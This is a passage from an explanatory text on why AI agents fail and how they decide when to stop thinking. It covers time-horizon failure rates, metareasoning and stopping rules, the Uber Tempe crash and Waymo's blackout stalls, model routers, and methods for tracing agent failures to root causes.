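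The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to reflect how errors build up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, but the reported 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, only 19% of the 50% horizon.

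Ord thought that a constant failure rate would suggest agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People do much better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) People being better at correcting their mistakes could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of more and less skilled people.

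Taken at face value, the Mythos figures mean that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. That could happen if the risk of failure fell as a task went on. Ord adopted this view in 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. A falling risk is hard to reconcile with the running totals and the puzzles, where errors became more frequent.

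These figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). If the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would fit a constant rate exactly. If the true 50% horizon were well above 16 hours, the departure from a constant rate would be larger than it appears.

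Even exact figures would not settle the question, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of 4.5 hours on half of the tasks and 125 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then 16 hours and its 80% horizon 3.1 hours, the same as the Mythos figures. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones.

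METR's data contain differences of this kind. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that, across METR's models, 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

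*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the kind of curve METR fits is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The Mythos figures meet this condition, because the 80% horizon is 19% of the 50% horizon.

Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities. With a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so an agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row more often than it completes a two-hour task once. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data, using runs from different batches so that a shared technical fault would not make them look alike. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising rate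 for each of the five most capable models.

Results from the newer release were less consistent. Three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising rate, but in a separate analysis limited to tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models did. The method also assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, which the data can't confirm. Even a clear rise could mean that the time a task takes people understates how much harder long tasks are for an agent, rather than that the agent becomes less reliable as it works. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

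## How does a system decide when to stop thinking and act?

A system can stop thinking too early and act on a poor answer, or think for so long that the answer no longer matters. The accuracy curves for reasoning models showed that no single amount of thinking suits every problem, so the system needs a way to decide how much to do. Researchers call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop. Metareasoning can go wrong even when the reasoning it controls is sound.

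### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Some algorithms produce nothing until they finish, so a system that runs out of time has no answer. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed using what they called anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever interrupted and give better answers the longer they run. A route planner can work this way by starting with any passable route and replacing it whenever it finds a shorter one.

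Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object before the object reaches the end of the belt, and it is more likely to be right the longer it analyses an image. It sometimes has plenty of time for one object, but has less time for each when several arrive close together.

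To divide its time sensibly, the robot needs a performance profile for each task, which gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of time spent. Here are two invented profiles:

| Seconds spent | Object A, chance of a correct label | Object B, chance of a correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 85% | 74% |
| 4 | 87% | 78% |

If the robot has four seconds for both objects, it does best to spend two on each, which gives an average accuracy of 74%. Spending all four on object A would give 68.5%. Dean and Boddy showed that the robot can find the best division by always giving the next second to the object that would gain most from it, provided each extra second helps less than the one before. When objects have different deadlines, their method works backwards from the last one, because an object that has left the belt can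 no longer use any time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling a system that contains several anytime algorithms. For example, a robot that spends longer interpreting a camera image may plan from better information but has less time left to plan.

A system that relies on a wrong profile will stop at the wrong time. Profiles are usually averages over past problems, so a robot that learned its profile from clean, well-lit objects will stop too early on a dirty one. Checking progress during the run can help. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) describes a method that accounts for variation in the algorithm's performance, how accurately the quality of the current answer can be estimated, and the time monitoring takes.

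Dean and Boddy also assumed that more time never makes an answer worse. A route planner can easily meet this assumption by measuring two routes and keeping the shorter. A language model often has no reliable way to compare its current answer with an earlier one, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What another computation is worth

A system can decide whether to keep thinking by comparing the likely benefit with the cost. The usual measure is the value of computation:

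value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of the delay

Suppose the delivery robot knows a route worth 10 points. A second route is worth 20 points with 25% probability and 4 points otherwise, so its expected value is 8. If the robot has to choose now, it should take the first route. If it can find out what the second route is worth, it will switch in the 25% of cases where the answer is 20 and otherwise keep the first route. Its expected result is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10, or 12.5, which is 2.5 points more than if it chooses now. The robot should therefore find out only if the delay would lose it less than 2.5 points.

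Investigating the second route helps only if it changes which route the robot takes. If the second route could never be worth more than 9, investigating it would be pointless, however uncertain the robot was about its value. An unreliable check is also worth less. If the check is right only 80% of the time, the expected result is 11.1, and the check is worth 1.1 points instead of 2.5.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this idea to decide which positions a game program should examine next. Their program soundly beat a standard search at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

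The value of an answer also limits how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that a system following the best stopping rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the route example, perfect information is worth 2.5 points, so if each computation deducts 0.1 points, the system averages at most 25 computations.

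However, even the best rule can exceed that number on a particular occasion. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, a system chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It can run simulations of the second option, and its estimate depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Whenever the two are equal, the estimate is the same as it was at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too.

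After two more simulations, the count is level again with a probability of 4/9 (the paper gives one-third), so a few runs will last a very long time. An investigator therefore can't conclude that a system's stopping rule was faulty just because the system used more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

### Two computations that are useful only together

Calculating the full value of a computation requires the system to consider everything it might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified this by treating each computation as if it were the last. They acknowledged that this assumption is "untenable in general", although their Othello program did well with it.

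The shortcut fails when one computation can't change the decision but two could. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, describe an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run simulations that predict whether the tornado will do enough damage to a city to justify evacuating it. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. Using the starting probabilities in the paper, the figures for one city are as follows:

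| Simulations so far, all predicting no serious damage | Probability of serious damage | Expected cost of not evacuating | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 2.0 | Evacuate |
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 | Either |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.67 | Don't evacuate |

Running only one simulation has no value here, because if it predicts damage, she evacuates as she would have anyway, and if it doesn't, the two choices have the same expected loss. A rule that considers only the next computation would therefore have her evacuate without running any simulations. But there is an 85.5% chance that two simulations would both predict no serious damage, which would reduce her expected loss by 0.33. Running both therefore has an expected benefit of about 0.29, and is worthwhile if the combined loss from running them is smaller than that.

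Hay and colleagues proved that looking only one step ahead can make a system stop computing too early but never too late, because the best rule continues computing whenever the one-step rule would. If a system that uses the one-step rule takes too long, the cause must be something else, such as a wrong estimate of the harm from delay.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

Deciding what to think about also takes time. In Callaway and colleagues' tornado problem, this hardly matters, because each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours and choosing the next one takes a few milliseconds. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, a manager with 24 hours and 15-minute simulations could run 95 of them instead of 96. But if a simulation took only as long as the choice, choosing carefully each time would halve the number she could run. The choices would then have to be good enough to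 make up for the lost simulations.

If choosing a computation takes computation, the result is a regress. The system might first decide whether that choice deserves careful thought, and then whether that decision does. At some point it has to follow a rule without examining it.

Calculating the best choice can also be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved this for three tasks:

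- Dividing time among several anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even if the system knows in advance exactly how much each will improve.
- Deciding which options to evaluate before choosing one is NP-hard, even if a single step is enough to evaluate each option.
- Choosing a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in is PSPACE-hard in general.

Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate the first task with a newspaper company that has three fleets of delivery trucks. The company receives its orders at midnight and has until morning to improve the routes. With five hours of computing time, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first fleet and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third fleet instead.

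Dean and Boddy's method handles this problem quickly when each extra hour of computation improves the result less than the hour before. But algorithms often have a setup phase that brings no improvement, and some start improving faster again after switching to a new technique. A system that gives each hour to the task with the largest immediate gain may therefore never start on a task whose gains come late.

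In the second task, the value of a test can depend on the results of earlier ones. A robot looking for somewhere to dig has time to test two of three sites. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because only gold would be better. Otherwise it should test for copper, which is worth less than gold but much more likely to be there.

These theorems, like those on inference and planning, apply to methods that must find the best answer to every instance. Conitzer and Sandholm note that fast methods may exist for the first task when the numbers involved are modest. The difficulty also depends on what the system is controlling. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that when a planner always finds the best plan in polynomial time, deciding when to think also takes polynomial time, although it is among the hardest problems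 that can be solved in polynomial time.

### Cheap rules learned in advance

A system can avoid the regress by using a simple rule that its designers set beforehand or that it learned in training. Doyle recommended that AI researchers generally prefer methods that lead to good choices without explicitly comparing the alternatives, since such methods should need less computation. By Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality, a crude stopping rule can beat a sophisticated one that uses up the time it was meant to save.

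Callaway and colleagues trained a rule for deciding when to stop thinking and act. It estimates the value of a computation by taking a weighted average of three benefits and subtracting a penalty for computing. The first is the benefit of doing one more computation and then acting, the second is the benefit of knowing everything, and the third is the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the computation in question. The true benefit lies between the first two as long as more computation never makes decisions worse on average. Training sets the weights in advance, so the system doesn't have to work them out while it is deciding.

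The researchers tested this on a task in which a system could run up to 24 simulations before choosing one of two to five options. They subtracted the cost of the simulations from the value of the chosen option and averaged the results over a range of costs:

| Stopping rule | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible rule | 0.660 |
| Trained rule | 0.654 |
| Looking one computation ahead | 0.60 |
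| Always thinking for as long as allowed | 0.20 |

The trained rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible result. It also reached 98.4% on small planning problems, though the researchers couldn't calculate the best result for larger ones. This is strong evidence that a rule that needs little computation can be good enough, but mostly in artificial tasks. The rule also assumes that the system has an exact model of how each computation changes its beliefs, and the time needed to calculate the benefit of knowing everything grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies were also limited to approximate solutions or small problems.

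### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before.

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph at night. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects of that type and the positions where it had already seen that object. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane.

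Each time the software changed the classification, it stopped using the earlier positions. For example, an object detected 4 metres to the left of the car's path and, a second later, 2.6 metres to the left is approaching the path at 1.4 metres per second. If the software then relabels the object as a bicycle, it stops using the first position and may assume that the bicycle is travelling along its lane. If it relabels the object as unknown, it treats it as stationary and ignores it unless it is directly in the car's path. So the software could keep detecting the woman without building up evidence that she was crossing.

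This looks like a reasoning fault by the standard given earlier. An object's past movement remains useful even when its label changes, and keeping a few old positions takes almost no computation. Uber changed the software after the crash to keep them. More time for analysis might not have helped, because the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the label.

The lost time mattered because the software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could increase. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before reaching her. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before reaching her, about a second too late, although it had been tracking her for 4.4 seconds by then.

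The software also had a delay for emergencies, which Uber called action suppression. When it found that only harder braking could prevent a collision, it held off braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

A check of this kind can be worthwhile, but the delay lasted one second regardless of how much harm waiting could do. With 1.2 seconds left, it would have used most of the remaining time. If a car travelling at 42 mph starts to brake 1.2 seconds from a pedestrian, and brakes within the software's limits, it hits her at about 33 mph. If it waits a second first, it hits her at close to its original speed.

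Removing the delay alone would not have fixed this, because the software was designed to only sound an alert and slow the car gradually when a collision was unavoidable, rather than brake at full strength. Uber later changed this too, so that the car would brake as hard as the software allowed in order to reduce the force of a crash.

The operator was the main safeguard during the delay, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it. The software's slow recognition of the danger was therefore only one of several root causes of the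 crash.

### Robotaxis that waited for advice

A driverless car can also take too long to act because it is waiting for someone else. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

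Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars have a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote team to confirm that this is the safest choice. The team advises the cars but doesn't steer them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a surge in confirmation requests that created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

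A car can reasonably ask for confirmation when an answer takes a few seconds, but each request lengthens the queue for other cars. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks once in every 50 minutes of driving, the team receives about 20 requests a minute and can answer promptly. If a blackout makes each car ask once in every 20 minutes of driving, the queue grows until about 200 cars are stopped, each waiting about five minutes for an answer. At one request in every ten minutes of driving, about 600 cars are stopped, each waiting about 15 minutes.

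A car that expects an answer in seconds therefore badly underestimates the delay that asking will cause during a blackout. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This information reduces the need to ask, and a car can also treat a widespread power cut as a sign that answers may be slow.

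Waymo's account is plausible but incomplete. It reports 7,000 successful crossings, but not how often a car failed to cross, how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered other explanations, which he called speculation. The power cut may have interrupted wireless communications, as some experts also told Axios. The cars may have rejected the advice they received. Or the company may have managed its queue badly, for instance by not prioritizing cars that were blocking others.

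The right fix depends on which of these explanations is correct. A larger remote team would shorten a queue but wouldn't help cars that had lost their connection. Under every explanation, the cars needed something better to do while they waited. An anytime algorithm is useful only if acting on its current answer is acceptable, and stopping in a traffic lane is often unacceptable.

### Choosing how hard a language model thinks

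The same choice arises with each question put to a language model. Some products let the user or programmer set an effort level, which influences how much the model thinks before it answers. The company chooses the default and can change it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default in Claude Code. Other products adjust automatically, either by letting the model vary how much it thinks or by using a router, a program that reads each question and chooses which model answers it.

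OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The router sent each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on signs such as the request's complexity and whether the user had asked for careful thought. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the router had been broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He promised changes to how the router chose between models.

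A broken router can produce worse answers even if both models work perfectly. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that the two models perform as follows:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast model | 95% correct | 40% correct |
| Reasoning model | 97% correct | 80% correct |

A router that sends only the hard questions to the reasoning model gets 92% right overall. Using the reasoning model for everything would raise this only to about 94% and cost much more. If the router breaks and sends everything to the fast model, overall accuracy falls to 84%. Accuracy on hard questions falls by half, so the overall figure understates the effect on people who ask them.

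A router also has to judge how hard a question is before any reasoning has begun, and a question that looks easy may not be. Deciding during the reasoning avoids this problem. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a reasoning model when it writes a word such as "wait", which often marks the start of a check or a new approach. A person or a second language model then considers whether the reasoning so far is sound and has reached an answer, and tells the reasoning model to stop, continue or change direction. The researchers also trained the reasoning model to follow this feedback.

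The method is based partly on a test with 200 maths problems. Continuing after such a word improved accuracy if the model hadn't yet found the right answer, and reduced it if the model had. But this would be true of almost any further reasoning, since a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, and the reverse is true of a right one. A working system can't apply the result directly, just as it can't apply the rule of stopping at the first right answer, so the reviewer has to estimate from the text whether the current answer is right.

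Wang and colleagues report that their method was 7.19% more accurate than QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with 81% less reasoning text. But the comparison limited the context window to about 8,000 tokens, which may have disadvantaged a model that writes long chains of thought. The shorter chains also don't prove that the whole system used less computation, because they don't include the work of the language model that reviewed the reasoning at each pause. That reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B.

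## How can a symptom be traced to its root cause?

An investigator can find the root cause of a symptom by changing one suspected cause at a time and checking whether the symptom goes away. The symptom alone is rarely enough to identify the cause. When ChatGPT's answers got worse at the launch of GPT-5, users could reasonably have blamed the new model, but OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, blamed the router that chose between models.

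### One symptom, several causes

The table gives rival causes for five common symptoms, with a test that helps to separate them.

| Symptom | Rival causes | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop | The code that should end the run has a bug, or the agent has no record of what it has tried | Add a list of past actions to the context. If the loop continues, give the ending code a finished task and see whether it stops |
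| Premature answer | The thinking budget is too small, or training rewarded definite answers | Raise the budget. If the model still answers at once, remove a necessary fact and see whether it answers anyway |
| Stall | The calculation is hard, or the system is waiting for a person or another program | Replay the run with instant replies |
| Confident error | A fact is missing, or the system gives too little weight to facts it has | Supply the missing fact and see whether the conclusion changes |
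| Forgotten fact | Software removed the fact from the context, or the model overlooked it | Read the exact text that the model received |

An agent's software may shorten or rearrange a conversation before passing it to the model, so the model may not have received everything the user can see on the screen. Reading the text the model received takes only minutes if the software keeps a record of it, but investigators can easily skip this step.

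### Changing one limit at a time

Suppose that the delivery robot's planner fails to find a route to an address. It may have run out of time, it may not have known that a gate opened this morning, or its rule of thumb may have skipped the right route. An investigator can restore the planner's saved state and run it again in three ways:

1. Give it ten times as long, with the same map and method.
2. Mark the gate as open, with the same time limit and method.
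3. Replace the rule of thumb with an exact solver, which checks every possible route on the same map for as long as it takes.

If the planner finds a route only when the gate is marked as open, it lacked a fact, and a faster processor wouldn't have helped. If extra time alone lets it find a route, the time limit was a root cause. If the exact solver finds a route but the original method doesn't, even with ten times as long, the rule of thumb is probably discarding that route.

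Changing one limit at a time can miss a fault with two causes. If the planner needs both the open gate and more time, neither change helps alone, and the investigator could wrongly rule out both. Three limits give only eight combinations, including the original, so trying them all is often practical.

Sometimes either of two changes could have prevented the same failure. Hakuto-R might have landed safely if ispace had kept the original landing site or had designed the altitude check for the new one. The change of site and the unsuitable check are then both root causes by the definition used here, and the investigator has to decide which is worth fixing.

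Investigators need to run a language-model agent repeatedly because it can give different results under identical conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and an investigator doubles its thinking budget. Three successes in five runs could still be luck, because the agent has about a 6% chance of doing at least that well even if the larger budget makes no difference. For 12 successes in 20 runs, which is the same success rate, that chance is only about one in 10,000.

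The case also needs a right answer. "The Illusion of Thinking" included some puzzles that had no solution, so no change to the models could have enabled them to solve those puzzles.

### Search error and model error

An exact solver also helps to distinguish two kinds of fault. In a search error, a system misses the option that it would itself have scored best. In a model error, it scores a wrong option best. ("Model" here means whatever the system uses to score its options, which need not be a language model.)

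Suppose that the robot's planner has to choose the fastest of three routes, but stops after examining only the street.

| Route | Planner's estimate | Real time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Street | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Courtyard | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Riverside path | 8 minutes | 25 minutes, because of flooding |

The investigator knows that the courtyard is fastest and runs the planner's own scoring formula on it. The formula gives 11 minutes, compared with 14 for the street, so the planner would have chosen the courtyard over the street if it had examined both. Choosing the street was therefore a search error. If the formula had given 17 minutes for the courtyard, the planner would have rejected it even after examining it, and the fault would have been a model error.

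The planner also has a model error, which this comparison doesn't reveal because the incomplete search hid it. An exact solver would choose the riverside path, which has the best estimate, and the robot would take 25 minutes instead of 14. Fixing only the search would therefore make the robot slower, just as drawing more samples can make best-of-*N* results worse when the reward model is flawed.

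The test is harder to apply to a language model. The obvious score is the probability the model assigns to a text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long correct solution can therefore score lower than a short wrong one, even if the model assigned a higher probability to each token in the long solution.

### A program that explained its own mistakes

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that diagnosed its own faults. It read simple computer-generated stories and tried to explain the characters' actions, recording each decision it made and the reasons for it. When an explanation turned out to be wrong, it searched this record for the cause.

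Cox and Ram defined the symptoms by comparing what the program expected with what happened:

- Contradiction: it expected one thing and something else happened.
- Unexpected success: it expected to fail but succeeded.
- Impasse: it tried to find an answer but couldn't.
- Surprise: something happened that it should have tried to predict but didn't.
- False expectation: it expected something that never happened.

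One scheme traces symptoms to 16 causes, all of them problems with the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input. The necessary item may be missing or wrong, or the program may have failed to select it properly. For instance, a program may lack a fact, hold a false one, or hold the right one and fail to retrieve it. None of the 16 causes is simply a shortage of time or computing power.

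In a story that illustrates the diagnosis, a police dog barks at a vase and an officer then finds marijuana inside it. Meta-AQUA's only knowledge about barking was that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so its initial explanation was that the vase had threatened the dog. The story later states that the dog barks when it detects the drug.

Meta-AQUA classified this as a contradiction and found three causes. It had the false belief that dogs bark only at living things, it had never encountered the correct explanation, and it had retrieved an explanation that didn't fit. To repair these, it first broadened its concept of what dogs bark at, then worked out when each explanation applied. In a later story, when a dog barked at a refrigerator, the program predicted that someone would find drugs there.

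The order of the repairs mattered because one repair could undo or interfere with another. Cox and Ram found that applying them in an arbitrary order could make the program perform worse than if it had learned nothing.

Even forgetting had several possible causes. Meta-AQUA might never have stored the fact, might have stored it where a search wouldn't find it, might not have tried to retrieve it, or might have failed to detect the cue that should have triggered retrieval. The program first assumed that the fact wasn't in its memory, and could drop that assumption if it later found the fact there.

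Meta-AQUA had two advantages that people investigating a current agent often lack. The stories eventually supplied the right explanation, so the program could detect its errors. Cox and Ram had also given it a library of the ways its reasoning could fail. They acknowledged that assigning blame has no general solution.

### When the reasoning isn't at fault

An agent can behave strangely because of the ordinary software around its language model. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They examined a sample of 385 faults by hand and sorted them into 34 types. The table gives the five most common root causes, along with resource limits, which were much rarer.

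| Root cause | Share | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data schema mismatches | 28.0% | One component produces data in a form that the next one doesn't expect |
| Dependency drift | 21.9% | An outside library changes, and the agent's software no longer works with it |
| State management complexity | 14.1% | Components handle the agent's stored history or progress inconsistently |
| Model interface instability | 11.6% | The software calls the language model in a way that its provider no longer supports |
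| Error propagation failures | 8.0% | Details of an error get lost on the way from one component to another |
| Resource limit violations | 1.9% | Data exceeds a limit such as memory, file size or context length |

The paper's counts add up to 361 causes rather than 385, and its percentages are shares of 361. The two most common causes account for half of that total.

Some of these faults would look like bad reasoning to a user. In one project, a wrong setting made the agent's whole process run several times, so the agent repeated its tool calls. In another, an agent didn't stop because the code for ending a run was defective. Raising the thinking budget or choosing a stronger model would not have fixed either bug.

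Shah and colleagues also found that dependency drift caused 26 of 28 installation errors, so an installation error is strong evidence of dependency drift. Strange agent behaviour, such as repeating steps or losing track of a conversation, is less informative. Of the 24 faults with this symptom, 12 came from state management. Stored state is therefore a sensible place to look first, but with so few cases, the true share caused by state management could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

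These results are evidence that an agent can behave badly without reasoning badly. They don't show that bad reasoning is rare, because the sample probably contains too few reasoning faults. It comes from closed bug reports and accepted fixes, and developers can repair a data format by changing their project's code but often can't repair a language model's poor judgement that way. The sample also includes 234 faults from frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and only 37 from finished applications.

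The researchers surveyed 145 practitioners, and about 84% agreed that the categories covered the faults they had encountered. However, one wrote that in many failures the model's output looked correct but was logically wrong. Others described agents that kept working after solving the task.

*LoLBench* (2026) tests coding agents on large changes to big software systems and analyses a sample of failed tasks from 28 agents. The most common problem was that an agent changed some of the necessary files but missed others, which accounted for an average of about 30 failures per agent. Mistakes in the edits themselves accounted for about 25. Both problems are much closer to reasoning faults than an incompatible library is.

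But the surrounding software mattered even here. With the same four models, the agent failed to find the right code about 12 to 16 more times in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, than in Claude Code.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent's run can last more than 100 steps, and the cause of a failure may lie many steps before the failure becomes visible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset, Who&When, to test how well language models can find the cause. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper calls an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

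People find this difficult too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argued that part of the difficulty came from missing evidence, because Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. The paper collected 220 failures with complete records and software for rerunning each system. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used Who&When again, with a method that traces errors from step to step and looks separately for loops. A language model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

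| Study | Conditions | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best results in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, plus running the system again | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When runs from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
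| Liao and colleagues | Who&When runs from automatically assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The rows use different sets of failures, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. A random guess at the step would be right 4.2% of the time on the hand-built system and 19.1% on the automatically assembled ones, which partly explains why the score in the last row is so high. Even in that row, the method named the wrong step half the time.

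Chen and colleagues' method for finding the step that caused a failure benefited more from complete records than from running the system again. Its accuracy fell from 30% to 17% when they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Running the system again helped it find the right step in only six more of the 220 failures. The method was also less accurate without the correct answer to the task, which is usually unavailable outside a test.

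Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about which step to blame. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is step 3. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the run could still have recovered until then. A developer could reasonably fix either step.

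*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how much this choice can affect scores. In one set of runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. The failures there were often omissions, and the labels marked the point where the agent gave up as the cause. GPT-4o scored lower because it tended to choose an earlier cause. When the researchers told it to choose the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set and 31% on another, but always naming the last step was still more accurate on both.

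Other mistakes come from stopping the investigation too soon. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that trace faulty data back to its source. In a typical error, an agent searched in the right direction but stopped about one step short of the cause. GPT-5 mini declined to name a cause in 60% of cases, but it was exactly right in 88% of the others. Gradual changes in the data were harder to diagnose than outright failures, because the agents noticed them but often used up their allowed steps without confirming a cause.

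Finding the faulty step does not explain what went wrong there. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a method that raised accuracy in identifying the type of failure from 18–21% to 42–46%.

Several newer methods test a suspected cause by changing it. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspected step, reruns the agent from there and checks whether it succeeds or at least makes more progress. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps and looks for the smallest repair that works. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation and replays the user's later messages.

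A successful repair is good evidence only if the investigator also reruns the agent from the same step without the edit. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time anyway, one success after an edit is weak evidence. The edit also can't give away the answer, because writing the correct answer into the last step would make almost any failed run succeed without showing why the agent got it wrong.

### Three causes of one decline

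In spring 2026, users of Claude Code reported that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the underlying language models.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | How Anthropic found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | User feedback after a deliberate change |
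| Earlier thinking deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetting, repetition and odd choices of tool | More than a week of investigation |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Removing lines from the instructions and testing the effect |

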